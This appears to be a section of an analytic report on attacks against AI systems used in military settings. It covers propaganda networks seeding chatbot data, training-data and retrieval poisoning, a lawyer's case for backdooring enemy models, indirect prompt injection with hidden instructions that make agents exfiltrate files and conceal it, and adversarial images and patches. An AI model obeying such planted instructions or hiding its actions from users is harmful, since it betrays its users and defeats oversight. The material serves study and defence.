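The American Sunlight Project argues that the sites' most likely audience is the automated crawlers that collect text for search engines and training datasets, mainly because the sites seem useless to people. They have no search function, scrolling often fails, and pictures overlap the text. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. The median Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. Yet the operators publish constantly and work to raise the sites in search results. The researchers named the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of material so that language models will repeat it.

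They also listed two motives that could coexist with this one, saturating the web and making claims more believable by repeating them in several places. DFRLab describes a further use, evading sanctions on outlets such as RT. A contractor paid by output would also produce many bad pages with few readers. Search optimisation is not conclusive evidence of motive either, because it attracts human searchers as well as crawlers.

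The argument from timing is even weaker. The American Sunlight Project dates the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but a footnote in the same report gives early 2022. NewsGuard says April 2022, and DFRLab traces the wider Portal Kombat operation back to 2014. If the earlier dates are right, the operators must have started with another purpose, though they may have changed it later.

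There is some direct evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a round table there on 27 January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard reports that he was addressing Russian officials. The Pravda network has spread Dougan's fabrications, but NewsGuard does not claim that he runs it. His remarks show that people close to the Russian state were discussing the idea, which makes it more plausible that the network's operators have the same aim but does not prove it.

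### What the chatbot audits found

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to produce misinformation. They repeated the false claim in about a third of their answers, refuted it in 48%, and gave no useful answer in the rest.

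Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and reached a different conclusion. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, running four sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
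| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two audits' results are closer on links than on false claims, and much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by someone trying to produce propaganda, and some of these included instructions for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a word of caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues required the chatbot to confirm the claim. They complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules, so outsiders cannot work out how much each choice affected the results.

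Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced chatbots broadly, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others treated the claim with caution, though about a third of them presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports.

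Their audit has limits, most of which they acknowledge. The 416 answers came from repeating 13 English questions on one day, and nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot. They also concede that a campaign could target data voids on purpose. They doubt that this one does, because it copies everything, whether or not Western media have covered it. But a network that copies everything will fill the voids anyway. Their explanation and the grooming theory are therefore less opposed than the title suggests, because the network puts bad sources in the voids and the voids lead chatbots to use them.

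Alyukov and colleagues expect the public to see such answers rarely, because few people ask very specific questions about poorly covered subjects. Intelligence analysts routinely ask such questions, so the audit's 5% figure greatly understates the exposure of an analyst who asks a chatbot with live search about a minor incident near a Ukrainian port.

### Telling learned falsehood from retrieved falsehood

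Neither audit shows that the network changed what a model learned. NewsGuard quotes a chatbot that claimed Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump and cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit early the next month, too soon for any developer to have trained and released a model on that article. The chatbot must have found it through live search, which makes this spoofing rather than poisoning. DFRLab notes that a search tool can block the offending site, but NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains and that the original Russian sources would remain available.

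The simplest way to tell whether a chatbot retrieved a false claim or learned it in training is to ask the same question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, the chatbot had retrieved it. If it remains, the model may have learned it, but it may also have invented it or gone along with a leading question. The claim's date also helps, since a model cannot have learned about something published after its training data ends.

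Text completion gives firmer evidence. The tester gives the model the opening of a distinctive passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. The test works best on a base model, which has been pretrained but hasn't had the later training that turns it into a chatbot. A long exact match is very hard to explain unless the passage was in the model's training data. A failure to match proves little, because models can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

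DFRLab used this method in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It first searched Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training datasets. In November 2024 the archive held only 37 articles from the network. A year later it held roughly 40,000 in English, partly because the sites publish a directory of their pages that makes them easy to copy. DFRLab then tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the openings of several texts:

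- The model completed an RT article of January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- It did the same with a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.
- It could not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although nearly 10,000 pages from that operation's news site were in the archive.

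Text from state media has therefore entered the training data of at least one major model. It is unknown whether Pravda articles have too, because this model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the network published most of them. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the material will almost certainly skew future models. Its own Doppelgänger result casts some doubt on this, because archiving 10,000 pages left no trace that the test could detect. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result, but a false story about Ukraine, unlike a rare trigger, has to compete with everything else on the web about the war.

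As a precaution, at least one developer removed the network's domains from its training data, along with others under EU sanctions (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

### What state media does to a model

Stronger evidence that governments already influence trained models concerns China, though it may not involve an attack. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for passages that overlapped with articles scripted or selected by the Chinese authorities. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was only 1.64% of the total but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, almost 24% matched. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the text.

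To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of web text. Each version then received ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets had weaker effects. The comparison separates the effect of official scripts from that of Chinese text in general.

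The slant remained after the later training, but most of the company bias that Graf and colleagues planted did not. English post-training may have had little effect on the model's Chinese answers.

Nobody outside the companies can repeat this test on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive official phrases, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. Messing, a co-author, later found substantially higher rates in newer models. Nine assistants also blindly compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, and 75.3% of the time they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government. Across 37 other countries whose language is spoken mostly there, models' answers in the local language tended to be more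 favourable to the government where the press was less free. That last result is only a correlation, and the researchers say none of their six studies is decisive alone.

They believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. China's government scripts news for its own population, and AI developers collect it as training data. Without an intent to influence models, this is not data poisoning, but it shows attackers that a government can change a model's answers by publishing enough text, without hacking anything, especially in languages with little other text.

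Inferring the culprit from a biased answer is risky. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared how four open models responded to ten Russian wartime narratives. The models shared a base but had been adapted for different linguistic communities. The one adapted for Ukrainians resisted the narratives least when the questions were in Russian, and the one adapted for Russians rejected them most firmly, so an investigator who judged by the answers alone would have suspected the wrong model.

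### Poisoning as a covert weapon

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes the clearest public argument for poisoning an enemy's military models. He wants the United States to corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian reconnaissance and targeting systems so that, for example, they misidentify American equipment. The article, which the Lieber Institute published on a West Point website about the law of war, presents his own views, not US policy.

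Conti's legal case rests on Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers intelligence activities. The code defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without open acknowledgement of the US role. The president must authorise such action in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Conti argues that secretly degrading a foreign targeting model fits this definition. An intelligence agency would lead, and the Pentagon would supply technical help, as it supplied forces for the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden. He also says that a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities allows its intelligence units to exploit foreign military technology under proper authority. The manual names no specific cyber techniques, and he reads it as allowing this one. The model has to be poisoned during training, so the operation would take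 place in peacetime, in preparation for a possible war.

The law of armed conflict does not formally apply at that stage, but Conti would follow its principles anyway. Planners would target only military systems (distinction), restrict triggers to clearly military situations so that the errors do not harm civilians (proportionality), and require a concrete advantage (necessity). He thinks the surest method is to use an insider, such as an engineer who works on the enemy's programme.

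Conti concedes several objections. China and Russia check their data and would try to detect tampering. The effect would be statistical, so nobody could promise that a system would misidentify a given vehicle. An enemy might keep using a damaged system and could blame the United States if the system then killed civilians. Such operations could also reduce trust in AI everywhere. The United States is also exposed to retaliation, because its military systems depend on open, commercial and foreign data. Conti accepts these risks for national security, provided that lawyers and commanders supervise the operations closely.

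The plan itself has two further problems. Conti lists academic pipelines and data repositories among the places where an agent might insert data, but civilian developers may use these too. If they do, the attacker can't control which models learn from the poisoned data, and the promise to hit only military systems is hard to keep. Conti also wants the enemy to lose confidence in its AI. That can't happen if nobody notices the backdoor, but its discovery would put the operation's secrecy at risk.

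Conti asserts that America's adversaries are actively developing their own poisoning attacks, but names no Chinese or Russian doctrine, unit or operation. It would be natural for either military to explore such attacks, but the assertion is weak evidence of what their planners intend.

### Has anyone poisoned a military model?

No poisoning of a fielded military model appears to have been publicly confirmed. None of the audits above tested such a model, and the Pravda network is known to have affected only public chatbots, through live search.

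The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety. An attacker would hide the operation, a backdoor shows no sign until its trigger appears, and an armed force that found one would have good reason to classify the discovery. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that somebody has poisoned a fielded model, and thinks that nine in ten such attacks would stay secret. The lack of a public case should then lower that estimate only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the estimate would barely change for any high rate of secrecy.

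The lack of public reports doesn't suggest that hidden attacks are common either, since it would be just as likely if nobody had tried, or if the attempts had failed somewhere between a web page and a finished model. GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025, so there has also been little time for an attack to come to light.

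## How can text that a model reads redirect it?

Pravda's operators can get a chatbot to repeat an article without tampering with its training, by putting the article where the chatbot's live search will find it. Besides misinforming a model, planted text can redirect it through indirect prompt injection, in which the model mistakes part of the text for an instruction and follows it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

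When a user asks an assistant to summarise a document, the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, usually with markers between the parts. Every token, including those from the document, can affect which one the model predicts next. If the document contains a sentence worded as a command, the model may predict text that complies with it, because commands in its training examples are usually followed by compliance.

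Developers train models to give the developers' instructions more weight than text in a document, and markers that separate the two help. But the markers are also text, and attackers imitate them. Training makes a model less likely to follow a planted order but does not rule it out.

The NIST reference work compares this flaw to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests the same kind of fix exists. SQL injection works because a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the database a command with a blank in it and supply the visitor's text separately, so the database can only treat that text as a value.

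The cure works because a database handles commands and values differently, which a language model does not. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully remove the risk. His argument is about current models and might not apply to a design that kept instructions in a separate channel throughout.

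### An analyst's assistant

An analyst reporting on activity at a port might give an AI assistant 40 documents, including local news stories, forum posts and files from a captured laptop. The enemy, expecting to lose the laptop, could have added a paragraph to one of its files in white type on a white page, with an instruction to leave a certain ship out of the report and not mention the instruction. The analyst would not notice the paragraph on opening the file. But the software that prepares the file for the model extracts the text and discards the colour, so the model receives the hidden paragraph in the same form as the others.

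If the assistant can only write a summary, the damage is limited to the summary. The ship is missing from it, and the analyst has little reason to look for the ship because they asked for a summary to avoid reading 40 documents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar case with email. A user asks an agent for urgent messages, and an instruction hidden in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it off the list. Because the list looks complete, the user misses the deadline.

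If the assistant can also search the analyst's files, the hidden paragraph can steer the search. The assistant might find and cite old reports that place the ship elsewhere, which would give a false summary genuine references. It might also copy material from restricted files into a summary that goes to people who are not cleared to see it. The enemy still receives nothing as long as the search stays inside the network. A web search is riskier because the query goes to an outside server and can contain words from a file.

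If the assistant can send messages, the enemy can obtain the files themselves. An injected instruction could make the assistant collect what the unit knows about the port, send it to an outside address and then write an ordinary summary. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, its published account of how it tested the model, Anthropic warns that injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions. The assistant could also send the instruction to a colleague whose own assistant reads and follows it. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on injections that spread between agents this way.

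The analyst could discover all this from the log of the assistant's actions. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people will, because the logs are long and complicated and most users look only at the final answer.

### False documents in a retrieval store

If an assistant answers questions from a collection of documents, a well-placed false statement in a planted document may be enough to redirect it, even without an instruction.

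Retrieval systems commonly use a second model, called an embedding model, to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and scores each passage by

score = cos( E(question), E(passage) )

where E is the list of numbers and a cosine near 1 means a close match. The system gives the highest-scoring passages to the language model. An attacker therefore needs a text that scores well for the expected question and also leads the model to the false answer.

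*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for answering from retrieved text. With five planted texts for each target question in a database of millions, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The size of the database gives little protection because the planted texts compete only with passages on the same subject. Five texts in a million are 0.0005% of the collection, but they may be most of what the model reads when somebody asks that question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number to one text per question and reported better results than existing attacks. The lower number matters most for a unit's own document collection, where planting each file requires an insider or a break-in.

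Both attacks target questions the attacker has chosen in advance. An enemy can't know how an analyst will word a question, but could guess its subject, such as a new missile or a recently appointed commander. The attacker must also be able to add texts to the database. *RevPRAG* (2024) mentions an easier method, which is to put the text on a website that the system later retrieves.

This method is the relevant one for a tool that grounds its answers in web search, as Gemini does on GenAI.mil. The 90% figure does not apply there, because a search engine ranks pages by more than their similarity to the question, and a planted page about a famous event would compete with thousands of genuine ones. The risk is greater on obscure subjects with few reliable pages, which is where Alyukov and colleagues found chatbots linking to the Pravda network.

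### Flaws in products and the officers' warnings

In November 2025 Air Force Times described two injection flaws that researchers had found in assistants people already use at work. In one demonstration, a user asked OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, to analyse a Google Docs file about horses. The file contained hidden commands, and the chatbot answered "Trust No AI". The month before, a researcher had told Microsoft about a flaw in its Copilot assistant that may have let attackers extract sensitive data, including emails. The article names no victims of either flaw.

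In the same article, current and former military officers and officials warn that enemies will probably use such flaws. Liav Caspi, who served in the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, compared a successful injection to "having a spy in your ranks". The comparison fits the analyst's assistant, which has legitimate access and can be used by the enemy without anyone noticing. Caspi has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Legit Security, which had found a vulnerability in Copilot.

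Some of the other testimony has little to do with injection. Andre Slonopas of the Virginia Army National Guard described a September exercise in which an AI attacker defeated human defenders who could read all its traffic. The attacker scanned networks and created fake accounts, which is ordinary hacking at high speed. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, said that China uses offensive AI "like nobody else", and that his company, Ask Sage, had stopped all of the many attacks against it. The article offers no independent support for that last claim, and the Army has bought Ask Sage's AI tool under contracts worth at least $11 million. An anonymous military official agreed that China appears to be the most skilled, but added that AI translation lets countries and criminals pose as one another. That would make it harder to identify who planted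 an instruction.

The vendors' admissions are stronger evidence because they run against the vendors' interests. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and said adversaries would spend significant time and resources on it. Microsoft wrote for the first time in its annual security report that AI systems had themselves become high-value targets. It also told Air Force Times that its systems remain resilient for defence customers. Nobody in the article described a successful injection against a military system.

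GenAI.mil opened a few weeks later, and TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* repeated the warning about injection. But the expert it quoted, Joshua Copeland of Tulane University, described a different risk, that an intruder who takes over a military workstation or access card now also gets a powerful AI console. That intruder would be the model's user, so they would not need to hide any instructions.

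### How often do attacks succeed?

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. The models were working as agents with software tools, in code repositories or on a computer screen. Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

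In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those. The published rates therefore understate the danger from an enemy who wants files, because an attack may achieve its purpose even if the analyst notices it afterwards.

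In other respects, the rates are higher than an enemy could expect. The participants saw the conversation their text would be inserted into and knew exactly which action the agent had to take for the attack to succeed, whereas an enemy would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

The researchers also reran some of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. An enemy without access to GenAI.mil could therefore develop attacks on the most resistant public model and expect many of them to work on GenAI.mil too. Some attacks needed hardly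 any adaptation. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. Gray Swan still runs the competition and compiles the best attacks into a benchmark, which developers now cite in their system cards. Anthropic's July 2026 card used 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the chance within 15 attempts as 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

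Astra and Opus 5 were tested under different conditions, so these two cards don't show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable. OpenAI's figures come from a later set of 1,810 attacks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse than in Anthropic's test. Astra was also tested with its safeguards on, while Opus 5 was tested without them.

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that the agent processes. A model that resists attacks from its user well may therefore be far more vulnerable to attacks hidden in a document. Astra failed on 0.21% of the hidden attacks, an eighteenfold improvement, compared with about threefold on the Gray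 Swan attacks. The two tests measure different things, but Astra may also have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red because OpenAI uses it in training.

An academic benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found higher rates across a mixture of older and newer models. When a language model judged the outcomes, 19.6% of attacked runs counted as compromised, compared with 15.4% under fixed rules, so a measured success rate depends partly on how success is judged. The attacks also made the agents worse at their assigned tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one, which suggests that an enemy who fails to take over an assistant may still make it less useful.

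Success rates also depend on the attacker's skill, which changes over time. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. In Anthropic's coding test that July, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8, or 17.44% when it answered without reasoning first. The test attacker had probably improved, since Gray Swan's tool learns from its attacks on earlier models, though the newer model may have been weaker.

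### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has an independent 1% chance of succeeding in each document (p = 1%) and the model reads 100 such documents (k = 100), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

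But real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually overestimates their success. The table compares its predictions with published results. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 results from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's July card. All the Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 figures are for models that reason before answering and have no additional safeguards.

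| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Success per attempt | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
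| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The gap arises because successes cluster in a few scenarios. In the last row, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in a single scenario. The success rate there was about 7.5% per attempt, which would make success nearly certain over 100 attempts. No attempt succeeded in the other 13 scenarios. An enemy who finds an assistant's one weak task will concentrate on it, and a buyer who knows only the average cannot tell whether that task matters to the unit.

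The number of attempts an enemy would get is uncertain. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But one planted page can reach many assistants, and each reading is another attempt. An enemy could also put the same paragraph in every file on the captured laptop. These attempts would be far from independent, since they share one text and perhaps one model, but the outcome can still differ between readings. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

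Even a test in which every attack fails does not prove that prompt injection is solved. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in all. If the attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.23%. At that upper rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have roughly a one in five chance of succeeding at least once. The result is still a great improvement on Opus 4.8. Attacks on that model succeeded in 81 of the same scenarios when it had no safeguards.

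These good results are also for a model that GenAI.mil does not offer. There is much less evidence about Gemini, the portal's only commercial model until the end of August 2026. A VentureBeat comparison in spring 2026 found that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Dziemian and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and 16% of them succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither figure is for the government version, which may have different safeguards.

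Tests of complete products would come closer to what military users have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest with prizes for injections that work against agents in the software where companies deploy them. One sponsor, Reflection, is among the companies the Pentagon has chosen to supply its classified networks.

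## How can false images and sensor data mislead a model?

Military models also take in photographs, video, and infrared and radar data. An enemy can alter a real scene, or a genuine picture of one, so that the model misreads something a person would still recognise. The enemy can also fabricate evidence, such as a generated satellite picture, which may fool people as well. Inflatable tanks, which armies built to fool human observers, are an old form of fabrication.

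### Small changes to a picture

To turn a picture into an adversarial example, which a model will misread, the attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L( f(x + δ), y ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, stored as a list of colour values, and δ is the changes that the attacker adds to them. The model f turns the altered picture into an answer, y is the correct answer, and L (the loss) measures how wrong the model's answer is. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and ε is the limit on it. Experimenters often set ε at 16/255, which lets a colour value of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 move anywhere between 84 and 116.

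Changes this small can work because the attacker makes so many of them. A colour picture measuring 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a model scored the picture by multiplying each value by a weight w and adding up the results. Moving every value by ε in the harmful direction would shift the score by ε × Σ|w|, which grows with the number of values. Neural networks are more complicated, but they behave similarly enough over small changes. The attacker's software uses the gradient to find the harmful direction for every value, moves each value slightly in that direction, and repeats.

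An attacker may also want a particular wrong answer. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as minimising L( f(x + δ), f(x_t) ), where x_t is a picture of what the attacker wants the model to recognise instead. Here f is an image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers, and L measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are. If the difference is small enough, the rest of the model processes the altered picture as if it were x_t.

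These attacks all require editing the image file. An enemy can edit a photograph before posting it online or leaving it on a laptop to be captured, but it would have to break into a force's network to edit one that the force's own drone has just taken.

### Patches in the real world

To mislead the drone's camera, the enemy has to change the scene in front of it, usually with an adversarial patch. This is a printed pattern that can look as strange as the attacker likes but covers only a limited area. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to counter patches and other attacks through its GARD research programme.

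Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, made patches to hide cars from YOLOv3, a widely used detector, after training it further on overhead pictures of cars. The detector gives each region an objectness score, its confidence that the region contains an object. Woo and Lee searched for the pattern P that minimises

highest objectness score + a × NPS(P) + b × TV(P)

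The NPS term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, the TV term penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, and a and b weight the two penalties.

In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best, reducing the objectness score by 85.5% on average. With real prints, a patch on the roof worked better because it was consistently visible from above. It cut the score to between about 20% and 34% of its normal value. An attacker who relied on simulation would have chosen the less effective layout.

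Distance is probably the greatest obstacle. The roof patch was about the size of an A0 poster, 1,189 by 841 millimetres. The sharpest commercial satellites record roughly 30 centimetres per pixel, so the patch would cover about four pixels by three in their images, too few to hold a pattern designed at 200 by 160 pixels. A low-flying drone would capture far more detail. Patches worn by people have an even shorter range in some tests. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), they worked best when the camera was 1 to 1.5 metres away, so they might work at a checkpoint but not against aerial reconnaissance.

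A slanted view compresses the pattern or hides part of it, and haze and changing light alter its colours. Designers try to account for this by scaling, rotating and brightening the patch during the search, but Woo and Lee found that adding simulated weather did not necessarily improve the patches and could make them worse.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. Woo and Lee assumed full access to the detector, including its parameters, so their results are an upper bound on how well the attack works. An enemy would rarely have such access to a military system and would have to design the patch on another model and hope that it also worked on the target.

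Adding another sensor does not guarantee protection. In *CDUPatch* (2025), a single patch kept the detectors' confidence scores for a car below the 0.5 threshold in both visible light and infrared. It did so from several distances and angles, though its effect varied with those conditions and with the patch's size. Fu and colleagues also cite earlier attacks on models that recognise targets in radar images.

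### Attacks that transfer between general models

A detector like YOLOv3 can only mark the kinds of object it has learned to find, while a vision-language model accepts almost any picture and any question about it. Its image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses these and the question to write an answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that an error in the encoder can spread into the behaviour of the whole system.

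Attackers can design pictures that mislead a commercial model without first querying it. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using only three public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They then tried the pictures on ten commercial models and succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. An attempt counted as a success if another language model judged the description of the altered picture sufficiently similar to the description of the attacker's chosen picture.

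The table shows how success depended on the size of the change, for three model families that also supply GenAI.mil.

| Limit on each change (ε) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 | Average of six commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 (3%) | 52% | 53% | 57% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 (5%) | 64% | 67% | 72% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 (6%) | 77.2% | 80.9% | 85.7% | 81.4% |

Nie and colleagues think such attacks transfer because different models represent pictures in similar ways. They compared the last few layers of two CLIP models with those of two open vision-language models and found clear similarities, often strongest just before the final layer. Earlier attacks had used only the final layer.

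Newer models resist older attacks, but that is weak evidence that they will resist newer attacks. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claimed success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Nie and colleagues ran that method against GPT-5.4, it succeeded only 29.1% of the time, but their own method succeeded 77.2% of the time.

Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help either. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at length. This may be because a model that starts by misreading the picture mostly elaborates on that error as it reasons.

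Altered pictures can also work outside a laboratory set-up. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that they fooled commercial chatbots when uploaded through the ordinary browser versions. In one example, three models took a panda for a dog, and in another they described a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples and give no success rate, but they show that the effect can survive whatever processing the products apply to an upload.

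Fu and colleagues took pairs of overhead images showing different types of land cover and altered each image so that a model would describe the other. The attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 50.0% or 70.6% of cases, depending on which of two datasets supplied the original image. It succeeded in 71% to 75% of cases against GeoChat and TEOChat, two models built for overhead imagery. Their specialised training evidently did not protect them, perhaps because it covered landscapes but not manipulated images.

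These were public images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the attack replaced the meaning of a whole scene. An enemy would more often want the model to leave one missile launcher out of an otherwise accurate description. The closest evidence comes from a different test by Nie and colleagues of whether models could spot unsafe content such as violence. The altered pictures reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

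### Signs that a model obeys

A vision-language model can read text in images, so an attacker can also carry out indirect prompt injection by writing an instruction on something the camera will see. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the text that users send to the model. The instruction works at any distance or angle from which the model can read it, while a finely tuned pattern may fail when the distance or angle changes. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses, reports that earlier work had shown that photographed printed instructions could mislead a model.

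A model's skill at reading and following instructions may make the problem worse. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), researchers put text on a picture of a tiger to make models say it showed something else, and larger models were generally better at following the text's instructions. The tested models are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist planted instructions.

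A rule to ignore all writing would not be safe, because a model has to obey some signs and disregard others, and the text alone does not show which. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) used edited street scenes to test models that plan a car's movements. One unprotected model misread an advertisement and chose to turn right, but when instructed to drive forward, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign. The same researchers simulated a drone that had to choose a rooftop for an emergency landing. Their safeguard rejected a misleading sign by comparing its text with the people visible on the roof.

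### Errors that read like a report

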